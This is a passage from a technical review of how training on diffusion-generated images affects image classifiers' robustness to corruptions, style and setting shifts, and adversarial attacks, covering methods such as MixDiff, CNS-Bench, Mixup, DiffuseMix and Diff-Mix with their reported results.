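Sastry and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection with pictures that resemble ImageNet photographs but belong to none of its classes. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random ImageNet picture; guessing gives 50%. DiffAug raised the average AUROC across four detectors from 78.23% to 79.57% for the plain ResNet-50 and from 80.80% to 82.02% for the ResNet-50 with AugMix. The vision transformer, tested with one detector,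 improved by only 0.29 points. They suggest that learning to be less confident about blurry images also helps a classifier detect unfamiliar ones.

### Recent results on ImageNet-C

In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested fully generated images at ImageNet scale. They supplemented about a million real photographs with up to three million images from EDM2, a successor to EDM. Their method selects generated images that resemble real ones but are not too typical of their class, because generators tend to produce too many typical images.

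On ImageNet-C, classifiers trained with these selected images did better than classifiers trained with images selected in other ways. The method also did best on TinyImageNet-C, where the test covered noise, motion blur, pixelation, compression and changes in brightness and contrast. These experiments compare ways of choosing which generated images to add, so they don't measure how much of the accuracy on corrupted images comes from adding generated images at all.

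Higher clean accuracy could also explain some of the advantage. With three million added images, the selection method gave a ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 73.33%, compared with 72.13% for random selection and 69.27% without generated images. As in the CIFAR experiments, a classifier that improves on clean images can score higher on corrupted ones without becoming less sensitive to corruption.

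## Experiments on natural changes of setting and style

Under natural distribution shift, training on generated images helps most when the test pictures are drawings, paintings or other renditions. The gains are much smaller on ordinary photographs taken in other places, where some classifiers get worse.

### How generated images could weaken shortcuts

If nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass, a classifier can do well in training by recognizing grass, and may then misclassify a cow on a beach. This kind of shortcut is also called a spurious correlation. More photographs from the same farms would not help, because those cows stand on grass too. A text-to-image generator can produce pictures from prompts such as "a cow on a beach" or "a painting of a cow", and each picture keeps the label "cow".

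Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, describe this as an intervention. An image depends on its class y and on environmental conditions c, such as background and lighting. In a biased training set, c helps to predict y. If a generator shows every class under the same mix of conditions, then among the generated images

P(y | c) = P(y),

so knowing the background no longer helps to guess the class. Adding these images to a biased training set weakens the shortcut but does not remove it, since the original photographs are still there.

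Traditional augmentation works on the same principle. Flipping a photograph teaches a classifier to ignore left-right orientation. But no simple rule for changing pixels can move a cow to a beach or turn a cartoon into a photograph. A generator can attempt both, though an edit strong enough to replace the background may also change the animal. The prompts also have to vary the features that differ between the training and test images.

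### Gains beyond higher clean accuracy

As with corrupted images, a gain on shifted images may only reflect higher clean accuracy. Effective robustness is a measure that subtracts this effect:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(clean accuracy).

Here β is a straight line, fitted to ordinary classifiers, that gives the expected accuracy on shifted images for a given clean accuracy. In the invented example below, each extra point of clean accuracy normally comes with 1.5 extra points on shifted images.

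| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-only baseline | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| With generated images, set A | 74% | 36% | 36% | 0 |
| With generated images, set B | 70% | 36% | 30% | 6 points |

Training on set A or set B gives the same accuracy on shifted images, but only set B makes the classifier more robust than expected from its accuracy on clean images.

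Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, compared 16 ImageNet classifiers and plotted accuracy on shifted images against clean accuracy. The slope of the line was between about 0.5 and 2.5, depending on the kind and strength of the shift. When the slope is above 1, a gain on shifted images can be larger than the gain in clean accuracy and still be no more than expected.

### ImageNet classifiers and Stable Diffusion

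In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 1.3 million images, matching the size of ImageNet's training set, from 80 prompt templates filled in with the class names. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch and tested them on four shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs that closely resembles the original test set. The table gives the results for one network, ResNeXt-50.

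| Training images | ImageNet (clean) | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4% | 25.0% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 40.6% |
| Generated | 32.4% | 21.6% | 37.4% | 26.2% | 19.4% |
| Real and generated | 78.4% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
| Real and generated, generator fine-tuned on ImageNet | 78.0% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 37.5% |

Adding the generated images left clean accuracy unchanged at 78.4% and raised accuracy on sketches by 15.1 points, so higher clean accuracy does not explain any of that gain. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 points on ObjectNet, the two sets of ordinary photographs. Averaged over all five networks, effective robustness was 14.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 16.7 on ImageNet-R, 2.3 on ObjectNet and 0.5 on ImageNet-V2.

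Bansal and Grover also report very high effective robustness for classifiers trained only on generated images, including 49.9 points on ObjectNet. This figure is not meaningful. A ResNeXt-50 trained this way classified only 19.4% of ObjectNet correctly, so the fitted line must have predicted an accuracy well below zero. The line was fitted to classifiers with far higher clean accuracy and does not apply to classifiers with clean accuracy this low.

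The difference in results between sketches and photographs tracks the distance between the training and test images. The generated images were closer than the real ones to ImageNet-Sketch (class-averaged FID of 210 against 248) and ImageNet-R (190 against 225), but further from ImageNet-V2 (223 against 179) and ObjectNet (255 against 224). Shidani and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern.

#### How much the prompts and the outside data contribute

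Some of the 80 templates prompt for sketches and renditions, the kinds of images in two of the test sets. Bansal and Grover measured the effect of the templates on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 130,000 photographs. Each row after the first adds another 130,000 images.

| Added images | Clean | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 28.4% | 49.8% | 74.8% | 42.3% |
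| DeepAugment | 86.7% | 45.2% | 67.2% | 76.5% | 44.9% |
| Diffusion model trained only on ImageNet | 86.7% | 27.9% | 55.0% | 75.6% | 46.1% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a" class | 87.4% | 35.7% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% | 76.0% | 47.5% |

Training on Stable Diffusion images raised accuracy on sketches by about seven points when the prompt asked only for photographs, and by 20 points with the varied templates. So roughly two thirds of the gain depended on prompts that covered the test styles.

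DeepAugment achieved more than four fifths of Stable Diffusion's gain on both sketches and renditions, and did slightly better than it on ImageNet-V2. Stable Diffusion had a clearer advantage on ObjectNet, where it added 5.2 points and DeepAugment added 2.6.

The diffusion model trained only on ImageNet did not help with sketches, but it added 3.8 points on ObjectNet. This model still brought in some outside data, because it was also trained on the other 900 ImageNet classes. Its results suggest that outside data matters far more for an unfamiliar style than for a new viewpoint or background.

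#### Fine-tuning the generator

Making the generated images more like ImageNet made them less useful for training classifiers to handle shifted images. Bansal and Grover fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the ImageNet photographs for one epoch. For classifiers trained only on images from the fine-tuned model, clean accuracy rose from 32.4% to 38.1%, but accuracy on sketches fell from 21.6% to 9.4%. When Bansal and Grover combined these images with real ones, most of the earlier gain on sketches disappeared.

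Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) also fine-tuned a generator, Google's Imagen, in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*. According to Bansal and Grover, a classifier trained only on the Imagen pictures reached 67% accuracy on ImageNet's own, unshifted test set. This shows that Imagen's pictures were much better training data for ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it is not evidence of robustness to a new setting or style.

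### Training on one domain and testing on others

Yuan and colleagues used a stricter design called single-domain generalization. They trained a classifier on pictures from one domain, such as photographs, and tested it on the same classes in unseen domains, such as cartoons and sketches. They repeated this with each domain as the training domain.

They edited each training picture with SDEdit and Stable Diffusion 1.5, usually making one version for each of the other domains. At every step, they trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on the original pictures and one randomly chosen edit of each. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domains.

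| Benchmark | Domains | No augmentation method | Best of ten other methods | Edited images, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 61.96% | 68.89% | 76.43% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 61.94% | 63.02% | 64.66% |
| NICO++ | Autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock, water | 69.95% | 70.63% | 71.12% |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 25.26% | 26.46% | 31.94% |

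NICO++ is the closest of the four to the cow-on-the-beach example, because its domains are settings, not styles. It also had the smallest gain, 1.17 points with short prompts such as "a sketch of an elephant". More detailed prompts written by a language model raised the gain to 3.74 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the short domain names in NICO++ describe the pictures too vaguely. On PACS, where the domains are styles, detailed prompts gave no advantage.

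These averages cover only the unseen domains, so they do not show how much of each gain would be expected from higher clean accuracy alone.

#### When the generator does not make the test style

In the main experiment, the prompts name the test domains, so a classifier trained on photographs and tested on sketches has already seen generated sketches. Yuan and colleagues therefore ran a control on PACS in which they generated every domain except the one they tested on. To test on sketches, for example, they turned photographs only into art and cartoons.

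| Training domain | No augmentation method | Test style generated | Test style left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 74.44% | 82.67% | 81.21% |
| Photographs | 48.78% | 62.94% | 57.54% |
| Sketches | 50.89% | 73.78% | 80.60% |
| Cartoons | 73.74% | 86.33% | 84.76% |
| Average | 61.96% | 76.43% | 76.03% |

Average accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that the classifier does not need examples of the exact test style. But accuracy fell by 5.4 points when training started from photographs and rose by 6.8 points when it started from sketches. Yuan and colleagues ran this control only on PACS, and the generator still brought in outside data about the remaining styles.

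#### Do the edits need the original picture?

On PACS, methods that preserve more of the original image did worse than generating images from the text prompt alone. Text-only generation reached 83.72%, seven points more than SDEdit, while ControlNet, which keeps an object's outlines, reached 74.49% and InstructPix2Pix reached 66.82%. Text-only generation also beat SDEdit on Office-Home, with 67.63% against 64.66%. These results are evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from changing the surroundings while keeping the object fixed, since methods that preserve more of the original should then do better.

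The gain on these benchmarks therefore seems to come largely from new examples in other styles rather than from precise edits of existing ones. Pictures retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data did almost as well as generated ones on PACS and better on Office-Home, so the generator may not be necessary.

#### Tests aimed at a known shortcut

Yuan and colleagues also tested three shortcuts: background, texture, and the link between hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities. To test reliance on background, they used ImageNet-9, which cuts out the main object and pastes it onto a new background. They measured accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. A classifier that doesn't rely on the background scores close to zero.

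The generated training images broke each link, for instance by placing every object class in front of randomly chosen backgrounds. SDEdit reduced all three biases, and text-only generation was the most effective method overall. The other augmentation methods helped mainly when they happened to alter the shortcut the classifier relied on. PixMix, which blends images with fractal patterns, alters texture, but it increased reliance on hair colour and gender compared with training without it.

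Here a person had to identify the shortcut before writing the prompts. Dunlap and colleagues (2023) automated part of this work in a method called automated language-guided image augmentation (ALIA). As *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it, ALIA works in three steps:

1. A captioning model describes example images from the target setting.
2. GPT-4 summarizes the captions as a list of settings and leaves out any mention of the class.
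3. A diffusion model uses the resulting prompts to generate more training data.

Dunlap and colleagues tested ALIA under a shift in setting with Waterbirds, a dataset built so that the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy there by 7% over other augmentation methods, with similar accuracy on images like those in training. In overall accuracy, ALIA beat every method except the baseline that used real data.

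ALIA does not check whether its images help the classifier. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* uses feedback from the classifier and the generated images to adjust the prompts, and reports better results with fewer images. Other methods look for images on which a teacher and a student classifier disagree.

### MixDiff and learning without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns general image features without labels. One common method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar features. Researchers then freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its features, using labels.

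Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2024), in *MixDiff*, replace one of the two copies with a generated variation of the photograph. If z is the network's description of the photograph and z̃ its description of the variation, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z̃)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity, z′ runs over the other pictures in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when z and z̃ are alike and z differs from everything else. A generated variation differs more from the photograph than a recoloured crop does, so the network has to find what the two have in common, which is mostly the object.

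The largest experiment used all of ImageNet and six shifted datasets. One of the six, VizWiz-Classification, consists of photographs taken by blind people, many of which are poorly framed or focused.

| Test set | SimCLR, real images | SimCLR with MixDiff | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 63.34% | 67.90% | +4.56 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 50.10% | 54.53% | +4.43 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 14.08% | 22.57% | +8.49 |
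| ImageNet-A | 1.64% | 2.22% | +0.58 |
| ImageNet-R | 23.71% | 34.97% | +11.26 |
| ObjectNet | 14.64% | 19.65% | +5.01 |
| VizWiz-Classification | 24.96% | 29.93% | +4.97 |

Accuracy rose on all six sets. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and VizWiz-Classification, it rose by about as much as clean accuracy, so those gains could come entirely from a generally better classifier. The gains on sketches and renditions were about two to two and a half times as large as the clean gain, so they are more likely to include added robustness. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, which would have shown whether they do.

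The VizWiz-Classification results are further evidence of this. MixDiff raised accuracy by 5.07 points on photographs with quality problems and by 4.86 points on those without. The gap between the two groups stayed at about 11 points, so the classifier remained about as sensitive to poor photo quality as before.

#### Where mixing did not help

On ImageNet-100, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues compared MixDiff with simply pooling real and generated images. They used only four shifted sets because ObjectNet and VizWiz-Classification share too few classes with ImageNet-100. Each cell gives accuracy after training on real images only, then after training on both real and generated images.

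| Training method | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, MixDiff pairs | 66.56 → 73.30 | 59.80 → 66.30 | 15.12 → 21.27 | 9.00 → 11.13 | 31.52 → 44.02 |
| DINO, MixDiff pairs | 66.76 → 77.96 | 57.90 → 70.20 | 10.13 → 18.89 | 8.52 → 12.85 | 27.46 → 37.50 |
| SimCLR, pooled images | 66.56 → 63.64 | 59.80 → 56.30 | 15.12 → 14.51 | 9.00 → 8.22 | 31.52 → 29.13 |
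| Supervised, pooled images | 79.16 → 77.92 | 71.10 → 69.40 | 11.43 → 13.96 | 10.20 → 10.98 | 36.55 → 37.97 |

Pooling the photographs and their generated variations into one training set made SimCLR worse on every test set. The images were the same as in MixDiff, and training ran for half as many epochs to keep the total number of images equal. MixDiff's benefit therefore came from pairing each photograph with its own variation, which teaches the network that the two show the same thing. DINO, a self-supervised method in which a student network learns to match a teacher, gained even more from such pairs.

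For supervised training, pooling lowered accuracy on clean images and ImageNet-V2 and raised it slightly on the other three sets. Those gains cannot come from a generally better classifier, because clean accuracy fell. The largest gain was 2.53 points, far below the 15 to 20 points that Bansal and Grover found on sketches. MixDiff's generated images are variations of photographs, made without prompts for sketches or paintings, which probably explains much of the difference.

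Another experiment shows that a classifier can lose much of its accuracy on other styles while its clean accuracy barely changes. Removing traditional augmentation (crops and colour changes) from 50 epochs of MixDiff training lowered clean accuracy only from 67.16% to 66.34%, but lowered accuracy on sketches from 17.99% to 4.91% and on ImageNet-R from 37.36% to 29.41%. The generated variations could replace traditional augmentation for ordinary photographs, but not for drawings.

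### Test sets made by a generator

Researchers also use generators to make test images, since photographs of every class in snow, fog and rain are hard to find. But a classifier may fail on a generated image of a dog in snow because of the snow, because generated images look different from photographs, or because the picture no longer shows a dog.

Bansal and Grover's results show how large the second effect can be. A ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet photographs scored 79.3% on real test images and 55.9% on images generated by Stable Diffusion. After training on both kinds, it scored 80.4% on the real images and 89.0% on the generated ones. Almost none of the 33-point gain on generated images carried over to real ones. Accuracy on a generated test set is therefore misleadingly high for any classifier trained on images from the same generator.

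CNS-Bench is a test set of 192,168 images generated with Stable Diffusion 2.0. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, eight in style and six in weather, such as heavy snow. Dünkel and colleagues took several steps to make failures easier to interpret.

#### Reducing the gap to real photographs

They first used textual inversion to make the generated images more like ImageNet's. This method leaves the generator unchanged and learns a new "word" for each class, chosen so that the model predicts the noise added to that class's photographs as accurately as possible. This narrowed but did not close the gap between the generated images and ImageNet. The FID between them fell from 33.8 to 27.1, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted generated images rose from 68% to 74%.

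They then measured each shift from an unshifted image made by the same generator, not from a photograph. A small add-on to the generator's weights θ controls the strength of the shift:

θ* = θ + s · θ_shift.

At s = 0 there is no shift, and at s = 2.5, the highest setting, the snow or cartoon style is strong. The add-on stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the image's layout forms, so the object usually keeps its shape and position. A drop in accuracy between s = 0 and s = 2.5 is therefore more likely to come from the shift than from the general look of generated images.

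#### Removing pictures of the wrong class

A strong shift in setting or style can erase the object from a generated image. Many researchers filter out these failures with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. On a set of pictures labelled by people, CLIP alone removed 90% of those that no longer showed the class, but also 36% of the valid ones. These valid pictures tended to be the difficult ones, so removing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. Dünkel and colleagues combined text matching with two measures of similarity to the unshifted image. Their filter removed 88% of the failures and only 12% of the valid pictures. In a final check, people judged that 3 of 300 sampled images did not show the class.

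A classifier that labels a cartoon picture of a dog "comic book", which is an ImageNet class, is counted as wrong, although the label is not entirely mistaken. CLIP was also used to help choose the test images, which may favour CLIP models as classifiers. However, of six CLIP models, three lost only 5 or 6 points of accuracy between s = 0 and s = 2.5, while the other three lost 10 to 14.

#### Comparison with real photographs

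Dünkel and colleagues compared their weather shifts with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object in unusual conditions. A ResNet-50 stayed at about 95% accuracy on the generated images up to s = 1.5. On the real photographs, its accuracy was 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog, although the fog figure comes from only 24 photographs. Even the strongest generated weather was easier to classify than real weather. They attribute this to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as low image quality and partly hidden objects. That may be right, but bad weather and bad photographs often occur together, so accuracy on the generated images is a poor estimate of accuracy outdoors.

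In a small training experiment, Dünkel and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on half generated and half real images. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a real test set, rose from 27.34% to 37.57%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.15% to 78.11%. Because clean accuracy fell, a generally better classifier cannot explain the gain, which agrees with Bansal and Grover's earlier results for styles. But the researchers had chosen their style shifts with ImageNet-R in mind, and they compared the fine-tuned network with the original, not with one fine-tuned for equally long on photographs alone. They also used a generator from 2022, so a current one might do better or worse.

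## Mixup and diffusion-based image mixing

Mixup makes new training images by averaging pairs of photographs. It needs no generator and adds almost nothing to training time, so a diffusion-based method has to outperform it to justify the extra computation. Two such methods, DiffuseMix and Diff-Mix, keep the idea of mixing but use a diffusion model to change what the pictures show.

### How Mixup works

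Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, take two random training photographs, x₁ and x₂, with labels y₁ and y₂, and train the classifier on

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ with the label y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Here λ is the weight of the first photograph, not the share of generated images. It is drawn at random from a Beta(a, a) distribution, which gives values between 0 and 1. When a = 1, every value is equally likely. When a is small, most values are close to 0 or 1, so one photograph dominates the mixed image.

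Suppose λ = 0.7, x₁ is a picture of a frog and x₂ is a picture of a truck. A pixel with a red value of 120 in the frog picture and 220 in the truck picture gets a new value of 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 220 = 150. The result looks like a frog with a faint truck over it, and its label is 70% frog and 30% truck. The loss is −0.7 log p(frog) − 0.3 log p(truck), where p is the classifier's predicted probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the classifier predicts exactly 70% frog and 30% truck. A prediction of 99% frog and 1% truck gives a loss of 1.39.

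Ordinary training uses only the photographs themselves, so the classifier's prediction can change abruptly between them. Mixup also trains the classifier on points along the line between two photographs. This encourages the prediction to change at a constant rate along that line, so that a small step has little effect. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that between training images, a Mixup classifier had smaller gradients than an ordinarily trained one and less often predicted a class that belonged to neither photograph.

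In a small example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), this smoothness makes the predicted probabilities slightly inaccurate. The inputs are −1 and 1, and 25% of labels are positive at −1 and 75% at 1. Ordinary logistic regression matches both shares exactly and predicts 63.4% at 0.5. Mixup's labels follow a straight line between the two shares, which gives 62.5% at 0.5. The logistic curve that best fits the Mixup data is therefore slightly flatter and no longer matches the original shares. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a case where Mixup fails to minimize the error on the original data, but proves that it succeeds under mild conditions.

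Mixup usually raises clean accuracy. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues report a rise from 74.4% to 78.9% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gain was 0.2 points after 90 epochs and 1.5 points after 200. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) examines how very long training can reverse the benefit. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), one explanation is that mixed labels are partly noise, and the network starts to fit that noise late in training.

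Mixup's benefit depends on mixing the labels as well as the images. On CIFAR-10, the error was 5.18% with ordinary training and 4.24% with Mixup, each at its better setting. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues mixed the images but kept only the label of the dominant image, the error was 5.17%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

Mixup also makes wrong labels less harmful. When random labels replaced half of the correct ones in CIFAR-10, the final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with strong Mixup. This could help with generated images, which are sometimes mislabelled, although a generator's mistakes are probably less random.

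### Mixup under attack

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 classifiers on ImageNet, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 4. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and takes one full-size step, and a version that takes ten smaller steps. They also tested perturbations computed on a different classifier. The table gives accuracy under attack.

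| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on the classifier itself | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| Ten steps, computed on the classifier itself | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| One step, computed on another classifier | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Ten steps, computed on another classifier | 42.7% | 59.1% |

The ten-step attack fooled the classifier on 99.6% of the images under the same limit as the one-step attack, so a harmful perturbation existed for nearly all of them. Mixup looks like a real defence against the one-step attack because that attack missed many of these perturbations. The one-step attack follows only the first gradient, so it fails if the loss stops rising in that direction. The ten-step attack recomputes the gradient after each step and can change direction.

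Mixup helped more against attacks computed on another classifier. Resisting such attacks matters if the attacker has no access to the target classifier, but it is a much weaker requirement than the adversarial robustness that AutoAttack measures.

#### What the theory proves

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, offer an explanation for the gains against one-step attacks. They first show that the Mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus extra terms that depend on how quickly the classifier's output changes as the image changes. They then prove, for two-class problems, that

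approximate Mixup loss ≥ approximate worst-case loss under an ℓ2 attack of size r.

If training makes the left side small, the right side must be small too. The proof covers logistic regression and a common type of neural network. With a = 1, the attack size can be written as

r = ⅓ × R × (length of the shortest training image),

where an image's length is its ℓ2 size. R measures how closely the classifier's gradient lines up with the image itself, taking the worst case over the training set. It runs from 0 to 1. In a small experiment with 100 artificial data points, R rose from about 0.00002 to 0.06 during training. An R of 0.06 would cover perturbations of up to 2% of the shortest image's length.

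The result is limited because both losses are second-order approximations, which are reliable only for small changes, and because the proof assumes that the classifier labels every training image correctly. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim robustness only to small attacks, mostly single-step ones, and leave stronger attacks to future work. The ten-step ImageNet result fits this narrower claim.

#### CutMix and other ways to combine photographs

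CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one photograph onto another and divides the label according to area. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) introduces a method that moves and combines regions so that the important parts of both photographs stay visible. The paper also compares several methods under FGSM, a one-step attack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under FGSM.

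| Training | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.86 / 36.08 | 76.33 / 11.11 | 57.23 / 8.15 |
| Mixup | 81.73 / 43.40 | 76.84 / 29.91 | 56.59 / 11.32 |
| CutMix | 82.50 / 20.66 | 76.80 / 13.62 | 56.67 / 12.81 |
| Puzzle Mix | 84.05 / 36.29 | 80.38 / 20.53 | 63.48 / 7.48 |

Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. CutMix raised the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy by 3.64 points but lowered its accuracy under attack by 15.42 points. Puzzle Mix had the highest clean accuracy in all three comparisons but was less accurate than plain Mixup under attack each time.

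### DiffuseMix: editing half of a photograph

*DIFFUSEMIX* (Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-step method to combine a photograph with an edited version of itself, so the label does not need to change.

1. InstructPix2Pix edits the photograph I according to a randomly chosen prompt, such as "snowy", "sunset" or "watercolor art", which gives Î. The prompts work like camera filters and should leave the object's shape alone.
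2. A mask M keeps one half of the original and takes the other half from the edit. The split is vertical or horizontal, and either half can be the edited one:

   H = M ⊙ Î + (1 − M) ⊙ I,

   where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and M is 1 in the edited half and 0 elsewhere.
3. The method blends in a fractal, a repeating geometric pattern, from a collection of 100:

   A = 0.8H + 0.2F.

If a pixel's red value is 120 in the original half and 50 at the same place in the fractal, the final value is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 50 = 106. This last step uses the same arithmetic as Mixup, but the fractal has no class and does not affect the label.

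An ablation on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs sorted by model, shows what each step adds. A ResNet-50 reached 85.52% clean accuracy when trained on the original photographs, 86.73% when fractals were blended into them, and 87.63% when trained on fully edited images. Joining half of each original to half of its edited version raised accuracy to 90.59%, and adding fractals raised it to 91.26%. On Oxford Flowers, training on fully edited images alone lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points, so keeping part of the original photograph matters.

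#### Clean gains over Mixup and CutMix

All figures in this table are clean accuracy. The last column gives the best result from a method without a generator in the same comparison.

| Dataset and network | Mixup | CutMix | DiffuseMix | Best without a generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.84% | 76.80% | 82.50% | 81.20% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 56.59% | 56.67% | 65.77% | 64.63% |
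| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.03% | 77.08% | 78.64% | 77.88% |
| CUB (bird species), ResNet-50 | 71.33% | 72.58% | 79.37% | 77.08% |
| Flowers, ten photographs per class, ResNet-18 | 66.81% | 58.51% | 74.12% | 70.44% |

DiffuseMix beat Mixup by 1.6 to 9.2 points, but it beat the best method without a generator by only 0.8 to 3.7 points. Many of the figures for other methods come from earlier papers, and DiffuseMix was trained with a consistency loss from AugMix, so some of its lead may come from differences in training.

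#### The reported attack results

Islam and colleagues report that DiffuseMix has the lowest error in an FGSM test, but the figures are almost certainly error rates on clean, unaltered images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they list errors of 23.16% for Mixup and 23.20% for CutMix. *Puzzle Mix* reports exactly these errors for clean images, and errors of 70.09% and 86.38% for the same classifiers under attack. The FGSM error listed for DiffuseMix is 17.38%, slightly below its clean error of 17.50%, which would mean that the attack improved the classifier's accuracy. The TinyImageNet figures for Mixup and CutMix also match the clean errors in *Puzzle Mix*.

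A second comparison on CIFAR-100 looks more plausible. Under an unnamed attack, accuracy was 9.8% for DiffuseMix, 2.6% for Mixup and 3.0% for CutMix. PixMix, which also blends in fractals but uses no diffusion model, reached 7.1%. All four figures are low, and they are hard to compare with other results without the name and strength of the attack.

On corrupted images, DiffuseMix had an error of 28.5%, against 48.0% for Mixup and 51.5% for CutMix. PixMix, which doesn't use a generator, had an error of 30.5%, so it achieved about nine tenths of DiffuseMix's improvement over Mixup.

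### Diff-Mix: turning one class into another

*Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diff-Mix, which uses a diffusion model to redraw a photograph of one class as another class. The method is meant to keep the background and was designed for datasets with closely related classes, such as bird species. For example, it can turn a photograph of a seabird over water into one of a blackbird over water.

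Stable Diffusion often generates the wrong bird when given only the name of a species. Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on the training photographs and learn a new "word" for each class. They edit photographs with SDEdit, using the new word for the target class and a strength s of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Some edits leave only fragments of a bird, so a CLIP filter removes the 10% of pictures that look least like they contain one.

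The label gives the target class a weight of s^γ and the original class the remaining 1 − s^γ. With s = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, the target gets 0.84 and the original 0.16. With γ = 1, the target would get 0.7, as in Mixup's linear rule. Wang, Wei and colleagues chose the formula by experiment and have no theory for it.

#### Clean accuracy

The main experiment used five datasets (birds, aircraft, flowers, cars and dogs) and classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average clean accuracy.

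| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 91.40% | 91.74% |
| Mixup | 91.48% | 92.27% |
| CutMix | 91.65% | 92.12% |
| Diff-Mix | 91.96% | 92.22% |
| Diff-Mix and CutMix | 92.03% | 92.46% |

Diff-Mix beat Mixup by 0.48 points with the ResNet-50 but was 0.05 points behind with the vision transformer. Combining Diff-Mix with CutMix gave the best average for both networks. However, Siedel and colleagues found that adding Mixup and CutMix to their stylized generated images lowered accuracy.

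Diff-Mix helped more when photographs were scarce. With five photographs per bird species, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 50.90% to 59.41%. With the full training set and the same image size, accuracy rose from 81.60% to 82.85%.

Diffusion-based mixing works less well when the classes have very different shapes. Turning a bus into a cat often produced unrealistic pictures, and on a general dataset with 20 such classes, edits within a class tended to help more. Dog photographs were also difficult because many contain several subjects.

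#### The background test

Wang, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on CUB and tested their robustness to new backgrounds on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto other scenes.

| Birds and background | No mixing | CutMix | Diff-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 59.50% | 62.46% | 63.83% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56.70% | 60.12% | 63.24% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.48% | 73.39% | 75.64% |
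| Landbirds on water | 73.97% | 74.72% | 74.36% |
| All images | 70.19% | 71.23% | 72.47% |

Diff-Mix added 2.28 points overall, about twice as much as CutMix. This gain is larger than the 0.5 to 1.3 point increase in clean accuracy on CUB, so it probably includes some added robustness. A control that used the same fine-tuned generator to edit each photograph within its own class reached only 70.28%, so most of the gain seems to come from moving birds into the surroundings of other species.

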